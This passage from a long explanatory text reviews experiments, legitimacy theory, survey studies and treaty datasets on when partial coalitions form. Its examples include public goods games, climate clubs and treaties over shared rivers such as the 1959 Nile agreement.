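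The standard participation model also assumes that any state may join, so all outsiders have chosen to stay out, and they usually do better than the members. It leaves out states that the members exclude, as Ethiopia was in 1959, and states that the agreement deprives of a resource. Governments in these models also never reject a profitable agreement because they had no part in making it. Experiments can test whether people reject such agreements when real money is at stake.

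## Laboratory experiments on groups that form without everyone

In a *public goods game*, each player receives some money and decides how much to pay into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund and divides it equally among the players, including those who paid nothing. Suppose four players have 20 points each, and every point in the fund pays 0.4 points to each of them. A player who pays in one point loses 0.6, but the four together receive 1.6. If they all pay in everything, each ends with 32 points instead of 20. Contributing, like restraint on the polluted lake, leaves the individual worse off but the group as a whole better off.

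In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) had ten groups of four play this game for 20 rounds. The average payment fell from 12.4 points in the first round to 0.7 in the last.

They then gave other groups a way to bind themselves. At the start of each round, every player said whether he or she was willing to join a subgroup whose members had to contribute all 20 of their points. The volunteers learned how many of them there were and voted on whether to go ahead. If they all approved, the computer took 20 points from each of them and they shared a cost of two points, while the other players contributed as much as they liked. If anyone voted no, all four players chose freely how much to contribute.

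Forty-four people played this version, and another 44 played one in which each point in the fund paid 0.65 to every player. They played in a University of Amsterdam laboratory, stayed in the same groups for 20 rounds and earned €23.90 on average for about two hours. The table shows what members and outsiders would receive if outsiders contributed nothing, and how often the volunteers went ahead.

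| Return per point | Volunteers | Each member receives | Each outsider receives | Volunteers went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 15 | 36 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 4 | 31.5 | (none left) | 69% |
| 0.65 | 2 | 25 | 46 | 38% |
| 0.65 | 3 | 38.3 | 59 | 37% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 51.5 | (none left) | 91% |

Without an agreement, a player who expects nobody to contribute keeps 20 points. An agreement is therefore worthwhile with at least three members at the lower return and at least two at the higher one. The standard model predicts that groups of exactly those minimum sizes will form and that everyone else will free-ride.

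The players instead formed a binding group in 43% of rounds at the lower return and 60% at the higher, and most of these groups included all four players (83% and 68%). The average volunteer thought it more likely than not that all four would join. When only three volunteered, they usually turned down an agreement that would have left each of them better off.

The chance to form a group raised the average contribution from 5.0 to 10.6 points at the lower return. At the higher return, the average rose from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Players at the higher return were already fairly generous when they had no chance to form a group, but they contributed only 8.5 points on average in rounds when they could have formed one and didn't. Failing to form a group may therefore have made them less generous, though the evidence for that is weak.

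### Resentment or bargaining

Kosfeld and colleagues explain the refusals by a dislike of earning less than others. At the lower return, an agreement among three members earns each of them 3.3 extra points but leaves them each 20.7 points behind the outsider. A volunteer who minds each point of that gap as much as losing a sixth of a point will vote no. At the higher return the gap is the same but each member gains 18.3 points, so only someone who minds each point of the gap almost as much as losing a point will refuse. Groups of three volunteers went ahead more often at the higher return, as this explanation predicts.

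The unanimity rule makes resentment look more common than it was. If three volunteers vote independently and each approves 61% of the time, all three approve only 23% of the time. So most individual votes on the agreements that failed may well have been in favour.

Players who cared only about money might also have refused. The groups stayed together for 20 rounds, so three volunteers who rejected an agreement in one round might get the fourth player to join in the next. Each would give up 3.3 points in the round they refused and gain 8.2 points in every later round in which all four joined. A refusal could therefore be a bargaining move, and the two motives are hard to tell apart when the same people play together repeatedly.

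*Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2016) provides a better test. The experimenters put undergraduates in groups of ten and reshuffled the groups after each of 13 rounds, so refusing to join could do little to discipline a particular free-rider. An agreement took effect without a vote once enough players had joined to make it profitable, and everyone could see how many had joined so far. The experimenters varied the number of members needed and the gap between what members and outsiders earned. The amounts below are in experimental dollars, worth ten US cents each.

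| Members needed | Outsider's lead over a member | Member's gain if just enough join | Agreements formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 96% |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 75% |
| 6 | 7 | 2 | 87% |
| 6 | 15 | 3 | 62% |

Widening the gap made agreements fail more often, even though members gained slightly more when the gap was wider. A player who cared only about money would have joined whenever the agreement would fail without them. The experimenters ran two of the four treatments at one university and two at another, but differences between the universities do not explain the result. The university that ran the three-member game with the narrow gap ran the six-member game with the wide gap, and the wide gap reduced agreement in both games.

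McEvoy and Stranlund also expected agreements that needed six members to form more often than those that needed three, because they leave fewer free-riders to resent. The six-member agreements formed slightly less often, though the differences were statistically weak. Six people may find it harder to coordinate than three. Agreements were also larger than predicted. In the game with a threshold of three and a narrow gap, those that formed had 4.3 members on average.

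McEvoy and Stranlund suggest another reason why so many of the groups in Amsterdam included everyone: players had to volunteer before they knew what the group would do. This objection is partly right, because volunteers did not know how many others would join or whether the vote would pass. But they did know what membership required, because the instructions had told them that members would contribute all 20 points.

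### Eight and twelve players

Refusing a partial agreement can be a useful tactic in a group of four, since there is only one holdout to persuade, but it works much less well in larger groups. *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (Detemple and Kosfeld, 2025) reports an experiment conducted in 2020 with 308 students. Groups of four, eight and twelve went through the same three stages, again for 20 rounds, and each group was paid for one round chosen at random.

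To isolate the effect of group size, the experimenters adjusted the returns so that a member's payoff depended only on the share of the group that joined. Each player had 10 points. Each member would end with 11 if half the group joined and 23 if everyone did. If players cared only about money, half of them would join in all three versions.

| | 4 players | 8 players | 12 players |
|---|---|---|---|
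| Rounds in which a binding group formed | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Proposed groups that included everyone | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Volunteers went ahead when everyone had volunteered | 61% | 86% | 60% |
| Volunteers went ahead when at least three-quarters, but not all, had volunteered | 44% | 11% | 13% |
| Average payment, out of 10 points | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

Larger groups were about as willing as small ones to go ahead when every player had volunteered, but in larger groups this hardly ever happened. When slightly fewer volunteered, the larger groups rejected most agreements, including ones that would have given members a large gain. With nine of twelve players taking part, for example, each member would have received 17 points instead of 10.

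Players were no more resentful in larger groups. In groups of every size, about a fifth of those who voted on nearly complete agreements always voted against them but almost always approved complete ones. Most of the others voted for the nearly complete agreements. But an objection is more likely when more people must agree. If one player in five always refuses, three randomly chosen volunteers will all approve about half the time, and nine only 13% of the time.

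Rejecting an agreement was also less likely to bring in holdouts in larger groups. After volunteers turned down a nearly complete agreement, a player who had stayed out joined in the next round 45% of the time in groups of four, but only 28% of the time in groups of eight or twelve. Participants kept rejecting partial agreements, and full ones rarely replaced them. This outcome was worse than the standard model's prediction that half the players would restrain themselves.

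The result depends heavily on the veto. A government that dislikes a partial treaty can usually decline to sign it but cannot stop the others from going ahead. If the eleven willing players in a group of twelve could leave out the one who objected, they would still find an agreement well worth having. The experiment more closely resembles negotiations by consensus, in which one dissatisfied participant can hold up everyone else.

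### Voting on a minimum

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, let players choose their own minimum participation rule. The 72 players played 20 rounds in fixed groups of six. They first voted on a threshold between one and six, seeing one another's intended votes, and the most popular number won. They then decided one at a time whether to join, seeing a running count of how many had joined, had declined and were still undecided.

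Each player had 10 units of experimental money. Joining an agreement that took effect cost all 10, and each member's contribution brought 4.5 to every player. In half the groups every contribution counted, so the best outcome was for all six to join. In the other half only the first three counted, as they might if three states could complete a project alone. Within each half, some groups had players with unequal returns (5 for three of them and 4 for the rest), but this did not significantly affect whether agreements formed.

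When only three contributions counted, requiring all six people to join would make three of them worse off and nobody better off. With equal returns, three members would each end with 13.5 and the three outsiders with 23.5 each, but if all six joined, everyone would end with 13.5.

| | All six contributions count | Only three contributions count |
|---|---|---|
| Groups chose the best threshold | 72% of rounds (six members) | 49% of rounds (three members) |
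| An agreement formed once the group had chosen that threshold | 95% | 47% |
| An agreement of any size formed | 85% of rounds | 47.5% of rounds |

When everyone was needed, the rule worked very well. Nobody could free-ride, since a player who stayed out would bring down the whole agreement. When three were enough, groups still chose a threshold of six in about a quarter of rounds. When they chose three, the agreement failed more often than not.

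In 29 of the 31 failures, the player whose refusal blocked the three-member agreement had voted for a threshold of three or more, and 18 of those players had voted for exactly three. They seem to have wanted a small agreement with other people as its members. Once three players had declined, the agreement needed all of the other three, so each of them was choosing between 13.5 as a member and 10 with no agreement. Some chose 10. These refusals may again have been partly tactical, because players stayed in the same groups.

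McEvoy and colleagues report that groups earned 87.5% of the maximum when all six contributions counted and 68.7% when three did. These figures include the money that players would have kept without any agreement. As a share of the possible gains from cooperation, the groups earned about 80% and 32%, a much larger difference. Each condition had only six groups, and the 20 rounds each group played are not independent tests because the same six people played all of them.

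In the models, a minimum participation rule is hard to believe because members would gain by waiving it. The refusals in Amsterdam suggest that some people would rather enforce such a rule at their own expense than let one player free-ride. Resentment can thus lend credibility to a threat that players who cared only about money would not believe. McEvoy and colleagues do not test this directly, because their software gave players no way to waive the threshold.

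### Who sets the terms

The experiments so far fixed what each member had to contribute. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm's *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2010) varied how much an agreement required and who set that requirement. When the rules required members to do whatever was best for them as a group, few players joined, as the models predict. When the experimenters required less, no additional players joined.

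That second finding goes against Harstad's argument that a modest treaty can achieve more by attracting more members. In the experiment, the lower demands only reduced what each member contributed.

Players did better when they set the terms themselves. Each member proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal bound them all. More people joined, and members contributed more. No member had to give more than they had proposed, which may explain why people were willing to join. But the procedure also lets the least ambitious member determine how much the agreement requires.

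Dannenberg and colleagues also compared voluntary with compulsory participation. They found that when everyone had to take part in setting the minimum, groups often came close to the best possible result. When people could stay out, some did, and the members became less willing to contribute. In a later article, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), they again found that players joined more readily when members set the commitment by this rule, but that voluntary agreements still achieved less cooperation than compulsory ones.

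Changing how members vote does not remove the trade-off between how many players join and how much members contribute. *Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compared unanimity, a qualified majority and a simple majority as ways for members to set their contributions. The voting rule affected both participation and contributions but made no significant difference to the players' overall welfare.

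### From students to governments

Experimenters can randomly assign people to different rules, which nobody can do with treaties. When agreements fail more often after they widen the gap between members and outsiders, the wider gap is very probably the cause. The experiments also show that some people turn down a profitable agreement because others would benefit more from it. It is much less certain that governments would do so as often.

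One reason for doubt is that a player who blocked an agreement in McEvoy and Stranlund's game gave up only 20 or 30 US cents in that round, whereas a government that blocks a fisheries treaty may give up a fleet's future income. In Amsterdam, three volunteers approved a partial agreement more often when they had more to gain from it, so larger stakes would probably reduce refusals further. But even at the higher return they went ahead only 37% of the time, although each stood to receive nearly twice what they would have had if nobody paid in.

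Governments also answer to voters and industries, who may resent a free-riding rival more than diplomats do, or care less about the treaty. Kosfeld and colleagues mention the Kyoto Protocol as a possible parallel. After the United States withdrew in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he did not think the protocol would succeed without American participation. His remark could reflect resentment, or just a judgement that a climate treaty achieves less without a very large emitter.

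Larger groups failed in the laboratory, but treaties among many states may still succeed. Many large environmental treaties exist, and Detemple and Kosfeld point to field research in which villages with 60 to 80 households organized themselves more successfully than smaller or larger ones. Villagers and diplomats can talk at length, trade favours on other matters and punish one another in ways these games did not allow. The field evidence does not show that a larger size helps, though, because successful groups may grow as a result of their success.

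The games reveal almost nothing about compliance, because the computer collected members' contributions once an agreement took effect, so nobody could join and then cheat. Kosfeld and colleagues ran an additional version with 52 players in which members could withhold their points but would lose money by doing so. Players took longer to learn the game but otherwise behaved much as before. But that penalty was automatic and certain, and few treaties have one like it.

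The outsiders in these experiments were free-riders who had chosen to stay out and who gained from every agreement. Members could not exclude anyone, tax an outsider's trade or take water before it reached another player. The experimenters measured members' resentment of outsiders who gained from their sacrifice. Under the 1959 Nile treaty, by contrast, outsiders complained about the members. People who dislike unequal shares might reject that kind of agreement too, but no player in these games was in Ethiopia's position.

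## Whether people and governments accept rules made by a few

A treaty among a few states places no legal duty on other states without their consent. But outsiders may have good moral reason to respect the agreement, or at least not to obstruct it, if it protects something everyone needs and treats them fairly. Political philosophers have tried to work out when outsiders have such a reason. Survey researchers have asked what people will accept in practice, which can be quite different from what they have good reason to accept.

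### A standard for judging institutions

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, propose a standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council. Later writers have applied it to small groups. Under this standard, a legitimate institution is morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance. Those the rules apply to then have a reason to comply whether or not they like a particular rule. For example, someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has a reason to follow even one that seems pointless.

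They set a lower standard for legitimacy than for justice. Governments disagree about what justice requires, and if each supported only the institutions it considered fully just, hardly any institution would have enough support to function.

They also reject the view that an institution is legitimate simply because states consented to it. Many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimate authority to pass on. Requiring every state's consent might protect weak states, but it would also give tyrannies a veto. Even a democracy's consent may mean little if the state is weak. It is very hard for such a state to stay out of the WTO, so its decision to join is scarcely voluntary.

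Their own standard combines several requirements. The right-hand column shows how each applies to two states that divide a river a third state also uses.

| Requirement | What it demands | For two states dividing a river |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic consent | Democratic states that respect rights continue to consent | If the third state is such a democracy, its objection weighs heavily |
| Minimal moral acceptability | No persistent violation of the least disputed human rights, such as physical security and subsistence | The division must not deprive the third state's people of the water they need to live |
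| Comparative benefit | Benefits that states could not otherwise obtain, with no feasible alternative that does much better | The treaty must compare well with a feasible basin-wide treaty, as well as with no treaty |
| Integrity | No gross gap between conduct and stated goals or procedures | If the two promise to respect their neighbour's interests, they must do so |
| Openness to challenge | Usable information, public reasons and a chance for outside critics to contest even the goals | The two publish their flow data and their reasons, and will revise the shares |

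Institutions can meet the standards of rights, benefit and integrity to different degrees, so one that does badly on one standard may still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough. Openness matters especially to outsiders, who usually know less than members about what an institution does. Outsiders may reasonably assume the worst about an institution that withholds information, which Buchanan and Keohane compare to a seller who won't let a mechanic inspect a used car.

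It also matters to whom an institution is accountable. As they point out, the World Bank has long answered to its largest donors, but this does little for the people its decisions affect. A two-state river commission that reports faithfully to both its governments is likewise not accountable to a third state that shares the river.

Buchanan and Keohane concede that their standard's ban on human rights violations does not answer the complaint that rich countries dominate institutions and take too much of the benefit. They leave open what fairness requires, because people disagree about it now, and expect continuing public argument to work it out. But when a few states divide a resource, the main dispute is usually over whether the division is fair.

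### The case for small groups and the case against

Diplomats and scholars call negotiation in small groups *minilateralism*, and they have argued about it most over climate change. Nearly every state belongs to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), whose members decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. A few willing states can move faster and ask more of one another. If they include the largest emitters, they can achieve a good deal by themselves. Falkner (2016), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, reports that proposals for climate clubs promise better bargaining among the main powers and stronger incentives against free-riding. In an earlier version of the article, Falkner (2015) argued that clubs could help restore the legitimacy of the global climate regime after shifts in world power had slowed the universal talks.

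Delay also harms people, many of whom have no vote in any forum. Emissions kept rising during three decades of universal climate talks, and Huseby, Hovi and Skodvin (2024), in *Protecting Future Generations Through Minilateralism*, stress the harm to children and people not yet born. A procedure that gives every current government a voice may still serve these people badly.

The political theorist Robyn Eckersley made the opposing case in 2012. Huseby and colleagues quote her description of exclusive minilateralism as "elitist, procedurally unjust, self-serving" and likely to defeat the UNFCCC's principles of justice. Those who suffer most from climate change have often done least to cause it, and a club of large emitters can exclude them from negotiations. But she accepted that faster ways of reducing the danger deserve careful consideration for the sake of just results.

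*Multipolarity Is Not Multilateralism*, a Eurasia Review commentary on great-power summits, argues that the legitimacy of such talks depends on their subject. Talks among nuclear-armed states about arms control can benefit everyone. Talks become illegitimate when the powers settle the affairs of absent third parties, as at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, which partitioned Africa without a single African delegate. Small states can often get better terms by playing rival powers off against one another, and they lose this advantage when the rivals agree among themselves.

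Supporters of agreements among a few states usually picture states that limit their own pollution, while critics picture states that decide what others may have. A group that cuts only its members' emissions hardly needs anyone's permission. A group needs a stronger justification if it penalizes outsiders, as Nordhaus's tariff club would, or uses up a resource they depend on.

### Consent, good results and the right to join later

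Joining a partial agreement doesn't always show that a state consents to it, though the agreement's defenders might argue that it does. In the example of the lake with ten states, a fifth state gains 120 by staying outside an agreement of four and would gain 50 by joining, so it joins only because outsiders face a penalty of 80. It still ends up 50 better off than with no agreement.

Suppose each act of restraint is worth only 15 to the fifth state, instead of 30. Without a penalty, it would gain 60 by staying out and lose 25 by joining. With a penalty of 90 for staying out, it would lose 30 outside, so it joins to limit its loss. It has consented, as before, but the agreement has left it worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Consent under a penalty shows only that joining was better than being punished, so the stronger the penalty, the weaker the evidence that consent provides about the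 terms.

Good results are a better defence of an agreement among a few states when outsiders share in them. Huseby and colleagues imagine that Russia, China and Iran agree on substantial nuclear disarmament, offer trade preferences to other nuclear powers that join, and impose mild sanctions on those that refuse. They think it would be odd to call this club illegitimate merely because it is undemocratic, and wrong to interfere with it. They admit that the example is persuasive largely because disarmament is so important. It also helps that the members give up their own weapons and that outsiders become safer. If two states instead divide a river and leave a third with nothing, they gain at the third state's expense, and a large total benefit does not justify the agreement to that state unless they compensate it.

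Huseby and colleagues also drop the requirement in Buchanan's later work that an institution should have acceptable origins. They argue that a club that greatly reduced emissions would deserve support even if it had begun in conquest. This is a persuasive reason not to wreck such a club, but a less persuasive reason to accept its terms, because the founders wrote them, probably to suit themselves.

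Giving other countries a right to join later partly solves that problem. The climate club that Huseby and colleagues defend admits any country that accepts the conditions of membership. In the computer simulations they draw on, members commit 1% of national income a year to reducing emissions, and a club with the right founders can grow until it covers a large share of the world's emissions. Open membership removes the complaint that the founders have shut others out, but it gives newcomers no say over the 1%, which a poor country may find much harder to spare than a rich one.

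Joining an agreement late is worth little unless the terms can be renegotiated and something is left to share. A climate club can meet both conditions. The 1959 Nile treaty allocated the river's whole flow, so a new member could have received water only if Egypt or Sudan gave some up.

Huseby and colleagues recognize that penalties on outsiders are the hardest part of a club to justify. They accept proportionate penalties, provided the club also respects human rights and brings a real benefit. But proportionality is hard to measure. A tariff might qualify if it costs a country less than the country's pollution costs others, but its government would want to know who estimated the two costs, and the estimates would probably come from the club's members.

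### What survey experiments have found

In a *survey experiment*, researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different description of an institution, and ask everyone the same question. Any difference in the average answers, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the descriptions.

In *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC?*, Gampfer (2016) surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States and India about climate clubs. He used a *conjoint* design, in which people judge hypothetical agreements whose features vary independently, so each feature's effect can be measured separately. The features included the share of emissions covered, the form of members' commitments, benefits reserved for members and sanctions on non-members. Respondents tended to give small-group approaches in general little support, but they supported some designs more, especially those that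 combined benefits for members with sanctions on non-members.

Resentment of free-riders could explain this result, as it may explain the refusals in the laboratory games. The result also suggests that a club acceptable to everybody would be hard to design. The United States and India are both large emitters, so they would be desirable members of any serious climate club. But a design that appeals to their citizens because it punishes outsiders will probably be unpopular with the people it punishes.

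Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding*, examined a different way of losing control. In February 2016 they described a "Global Climate Conference" of 190 countries to 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States. They told some respondents that the conference decided by consensus and others that it decided by majority vote. They also varied whether its decisions took effect automatically or only after the national legislature approved them. Respondents then said whether the conference served an important role in society and whether it should continue to make decisions.

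Neither change significantly affected the average answers. People had understood the implications, since they recognized that automatic implementation left their own country with less control. Excluding those who failed a comprehension question twice (about a fifth of the Americans and 15% of the Germans) did not alter the result.

However, the experiment could not rule out a fairly large effect. The version with the most international authority could have differed from the version with the least by as much as 13 percentage points in the United States and 15 in Germany in the chance that a person agreed the conference served an important role. People who were more interested in international politics considered the conference more legitimate when it had more authority, the opposite of what one might expect if the public wanted to protect national sovereignty.

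Majority voting can impose a rule on a country that voted against it, which somewhat resembles a rule made by a few, but the outvoted country still had a vote. Anderson and colleagues did not ask anyone about a conference that excluded their country.

The largest of the three studies, *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019), compared the appeal of good procedure with that of good performance. Between September and November 2016, the polling company YouGov questioned 1,393 people in the United States, 1,586 in Germany, 1,384 in South Africa and 1,358 in the Philippines. Each respondent considered the UN's work on military conflict, the UN's work on climate change and the IMF's work on the economy. Some first read one favourable sentence about the organization, for instance that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts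 in public, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organization from 0 to 10.

| What the sentence described | Rise in confidence, all fields together | Fields with a significant effect of their own |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 | Economy, security |
| Efficient decision-making | 0.46 | Economy |
| Open decision-making | 0.43 | Economy, security |
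| Equal distribution of benefits | 0.38 | Economy |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.37 | Economy |
| An equal say in decisions | 0.26 | None |

All six effects were statistically significant when the three fields were combined, so both procedure and performance seem to matter. The effects are modest, as would be expected from a single sentence. The largest is about as big as the difference between the control group's confidence in the Security Council and its confidence in the IMF.

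An equal say in decisions, which rule by a few most obviously lacks, had the smallest effect. This is not enough to conclude that people care less about who makes the rules than about whether the rules work, because the figures for the different sentences are fairly close together and each sentence is only one way of expressing a broad idea. Dellmuth and colleagues also chose favourable descriptions, knowing that people respond more strongly to bad news. Hearing that one's country has no say might reduce confidence by more than hearing that it has an equal say increases it.

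The control group read nothing, so some of the rise might come from reading anything complimentary. Dellmuth and colleagues reply that such a general effect should have appeared in every field, yet none of the sentences had a significant effect for climate change. They suggest that people may already have had settled views on the UN's climate work, less than a year after the Paris Agreement was signed. If so, any compliment would have had little effect on views of that work, which weakens their reply.

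They also cite a study by Tana Johnson, who found that organizations which give states such as the United States and Russia a special say are seen as less legitimate. Her study supports the objection to rule by the powerful more directly, but it compares existing organizations, which differ in many other ways that might affect what people think of them.

### Whose opinions the evidence covers

These studies mainly concern citizens of states that belong to the institution being studied or would probably be asked to join it. Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States are all members of the UN and the IMF. Filipinos and South Africans are the closest to outsiders, because their countries have no permanent seat on the Security Council and little weight in the IMF. But the main results pool all four countries, so they do not show whether an equal say matters more to people whose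 governments have less say.

Citizens of excluded states differ from everyone in these experiments because their government has no vote to lose, and the agreement may leave them with less water or trade. Researchers could test how much exclusion itself matters by describing a river treaty to people in one country and randomly varying whether their government had signed it, refused to sign or never been invited. They could separately vary whether the treaty left the country with more water or less. Objections to a government not being invited would concern the procedure if people raised them even when their country gained water, and the result if they raised them only when it lost water.

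Some evidence on governments comes from climate diplomacy. Linköping University reports that its researchers Hjerpe and Nasiritousi surveyed participants in the UN climate talks. Close to a thousand people from governments and other organizations replied. They preferred forums led by states and open to many of them, like the UNFCCC. Support for clubs was weak in all parts of the world, including the regions that a club of large emitters would be most likely to include.

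People who attend UN negotiations are likely to think well of them, and many depend on them for their influence. A delegate who criticizes clubs in a questionnaire may still work for a government that joins one when the terms are good. Diplomatic protests, such as Ethiopia's complaints about the Nile treaty, show more about a government's official position, but a government may protest to improve its bargaining position as well as from conviction.

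### Does legitimacy make states comply?

A treaty that members consider legitimate ought to be easier to keep. Buchanan and Keohane argue that moral commitment can preserve support for a valuable institution when self-interest shifts or threats are not credible. Elected governments also have to defend burdensome obligations to voters, who will tolerate them more readily if they accept the body that imposed them. States outside the treaty have no rules to comply with, so legitimacy could only affect their other conduct, such as whether they join or refrain from taking the fish that members leave in the water.

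The survey experiments measure what people say about an institution, so they do not test any of this. For those opinions to change what a government does, voters have to care enough to press the matter, and the government has to respond. Dellmuth and colleagues mention compliance as a reason to study legitimacy, but they measured confidence.

If researchers found that states comply better with the treaties their citizens trust, the trust might have caused the compliance, but it is at least as plausible that the compliance caused the trust. A treaty is more likely to solve the problem it addresses when members keep their promises, and respondents in the four-country experiment had more confidence in organizations that solved problems. Researchers could therefore find this pattern even if trust had no influence on compliance.

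Shallow treaties would create the same pattern, because members comply without changing what they do and nobody has much reason to complain. Self-interest can also create it, since a government that gains from a treaty is inclined to keep it and to call it fair. Researchers cannot randomly assign legitimacy to treaties the way they randomly assign wording to survey respondents.

The most useful cases would be those where compliance becomes expensive. In the earlier example of three states on a river, downstream state C would do better during a severe drought if it stopped paying its neighbours for water. C might pay anyway if it considered the agreement legitimate, while a government that cared only about that year's balance would stop. But a payment in a dry year would by itself be weak evidence that C considered the agreement legitimate, because a patient government might also pay to keep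 the water coming in wetter years.

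## What the records of river treaties show

Researchers cannot run laboratory experiments on governments, but they can study the long record of treaties and disputes over shared rivers. Some note who signed each treaty, what it covers and which clauses it contains. Many of them use Oregon State University's Transboundary Freshwater Dispute Database. Others search news reports and list the disputes and acts of cooperation between states that share a river.

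*Why are there so few basin-wide treaties?* (Dinar, De Stefano and colleagues, 2019) uses two lists of events. One has 2,586 events from 1948 to 2008, scored from −7 (war) to +7 (voluntary merger of two countries). The other has 4,797 events from 1997 to 2007, almost twice as many in a much shorter period. The amount of conflict or cooperation that researchers find therefore depends heavily on where they look and what they count as an event.

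Zawahri, Dinar and Nigatu (2014), in *Governing international freshwater resources*, compiled 392 river treaties signed between 1945 and 2007, leaving out 79 in which colonial powers negotiated for their colonies. They counted 261 international rivers, of which 226 have two riparians and 35 have three or more, though published counts differ. Almost all of the 35 have some kind of treaty, but Dinar and colleagues cite an estimate that only 13% of rivers with three or more riparians have a basin-wide one.

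The 2014 dataset has a separate entry for each pair of states that a treaty binds on a given river:

| Type of treaty | Pairs of states |
|---|---|
| Two members, on a river with two riparians | 149 |
| Two members, on a river with three or more riparians | 257 |
| Three or more members, but not every riparian | 732 |
| Every riparian, on a river with three or more | 195 |

These pairs are easy to mistake for treaties. The User's Guide to the UN Watercourses Convention lists 195 of 1,084 agreements as basin-wide, and its figures seem to come from this dataset. In the dataset, 195 is the number of pairs of states in basin-wide treaties, and the pairs on rivers with three or more riparian states add up to 1,184 rather than 1,084.

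The table counts pairs of states, so a treaty between two states adds one pair and a treaty among five adds ten. This makes two-state treaties look rarer than they are. If every larger treaty had five members, the 927 pairs in the last two rows would come from about 93 treaties, and two-state treaties would make up nearly three-quarters of those on rivers with three or more riparians. If the larger treaties had four members each, the share would be about 62%. The record for the La Plata in South America is consistent with this. Its five riparians signed 16 treaties between 1946 and 2007, and only three included all five states.

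### Why states sign in pairs

In *Fragmented Governance of International Rivers*, Zawahri and Mitchell (2011) used statistical models to compare how two-state and larger treaties form. They concluded that the type of treaty depends on what the states want from the river, how power is distributed among them, and transaction costs, meaning the time, money and effort needed to reach an agreement and keep it working.

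In Dinar and colleagues' simple model, each new member adds less to the joint gains and more to the transaction costs than the one before. Suppose two states gain 100 from managing a river together and spend 20 on reaching and running the agreement. A third member adds 40 to the gains and 25 to the costs, and a fourth adds 20 to the gains and 35 to the costs. The best size is then three members, who share a net gain of 95, compared with 80 for two or four members.

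Nobody free-rides in this example, but free-riding kept the group on the polluted lake small. A mediator needs to know which problem a river has, because better data or a shared secretariat can make bargaining easier but will not persuade a free-rider to give up its advantage.

Power may also affect how many states sign. A strong state can often get better terms by dealing with its neighbours one at a time, as India did when it signed a treaty on the Ganges with Bangladesh alone in 1996. Dinar and colleagues measured each state's power by its share of the world's population, city dwellers, steel output, energy use, soldiers and military spending. They found that a smaller share of the riparian states signed when a powerful state was involved. But the result depends on how one measures power, because two other measures in the same regression, meant to capture wealth, have the opposite association.

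If it is right, some partial agreements are what the strongest riparian wanted, not a second choice after basin-wide talks failed. That would weaken the argument that the members acted without their neighbours only because a larger negotiation was impractical.

### Whether larger treaties are shallower

The models predict that demanding treaties attract few members. Zawahri and colleagues therefore expected treaties between two states to deal with pollution and the division of water, which require governments to change what they do. They expected larger groups to prefer dams, navigation and other projects that benefit everyone, and to build stronger institutions because cheating is harder to detect among many members.

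The table compares larger treaties with two-state treaties on rivers shared by at least three states. The figures come from converting the coefficients in the first version of each model.

| | Three or more members, but not every riparian | Every riparian |
|---|---|---|
| Odds that the treaty covers the environment | 2.9 times as high | 1.3 times as high (possibly chance) |
| Odds that it allocates quantities of water | 0.28 times as high | 0.27 times as high |
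| Number of economic development topics | 32% more | 39% fewer |
| Number of institutional features | 60% more | 29% fewer |

The result for the environment contradicts the prediction, and Zawahri and colleagues conclude that negotiations among several states can produce deep cooperation. They cite the Danube and the Rhine, where groups of states have worked together on water quality. In other versions of the model, basin-wide treaties also covered the environment significantly more often than two-state treaties did.

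However, their measure of depth is crude. A treaty counts as covering the environment if it mentions an environmental issue, so a promise to bear water quality in mind counts as much as a strict limit on discharges. A clause that allocates water is a better sign of depth, because a state may have to cut off farmers or cities in a dry year to honour it. On that measure, treaties with more members look much shallower, as the models predict. The researchers also found that treaties on either subject became less likely as more states negotiated.

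Large treaties also dominate the data, because a treaty among ten states appears as 45 pairs of states, all with the same contents, while a treaty between two states appears once. A few large environmental treaties could therefore produce much of the apparent link between membership and environmental cooperation.

The finding on water has another explanation besides the difficulty of bargaining among many states. Two states can divide a river more easily if they don't have to leave any water for a third. The 1959 treaty between Egypt and Sudan was precise and demanding for its members partly because it gave no water to the lands upstream. The treaties that look deepest in these data may be the ones in which outsiders stand to lose the most.

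Basin-wide treaties, which include every riparian state, are less likely than two-state treaties to have clauses on monitoring, dispute settlement or enforcement. The odds are about a third as high for each type of clause. Treaties among several but not all riparians have more monitoring and dispute settlement clauses than two-state treaties, and their odds of having a river commission are about three times as high. The difference in enforcement clauses between these two groups could be due to chance. Governments that insist on including every riparian may therefore have to give up some of the clauses that would help them hold one another to the agreement.

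### Which clauses go with fewer disputes

Tir and Stinnett (2012), in *Weathering climate change*, asked whether such clauses help keep the peace. They looked for four features in river treaties and found monitoring in 47%, dispute settlement in 35%, an intergovernmental organization such as a river commission in 35%, and enforcement in 7%. More than a quarter of the treaties had none of the four.

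They then followed pairs of states that had signed any of 315 agreements and recorded whether a militarized dispute began between them in each year. A militarized dispute is one in which a state threatens, displays or uses military force. They scored each pair from 0 to 4 by the number of features in its latest treaty. Their main model covered 6,620 pair-years and accounted for water scarcity, trade, alliances, distance, relative power and several other influences.

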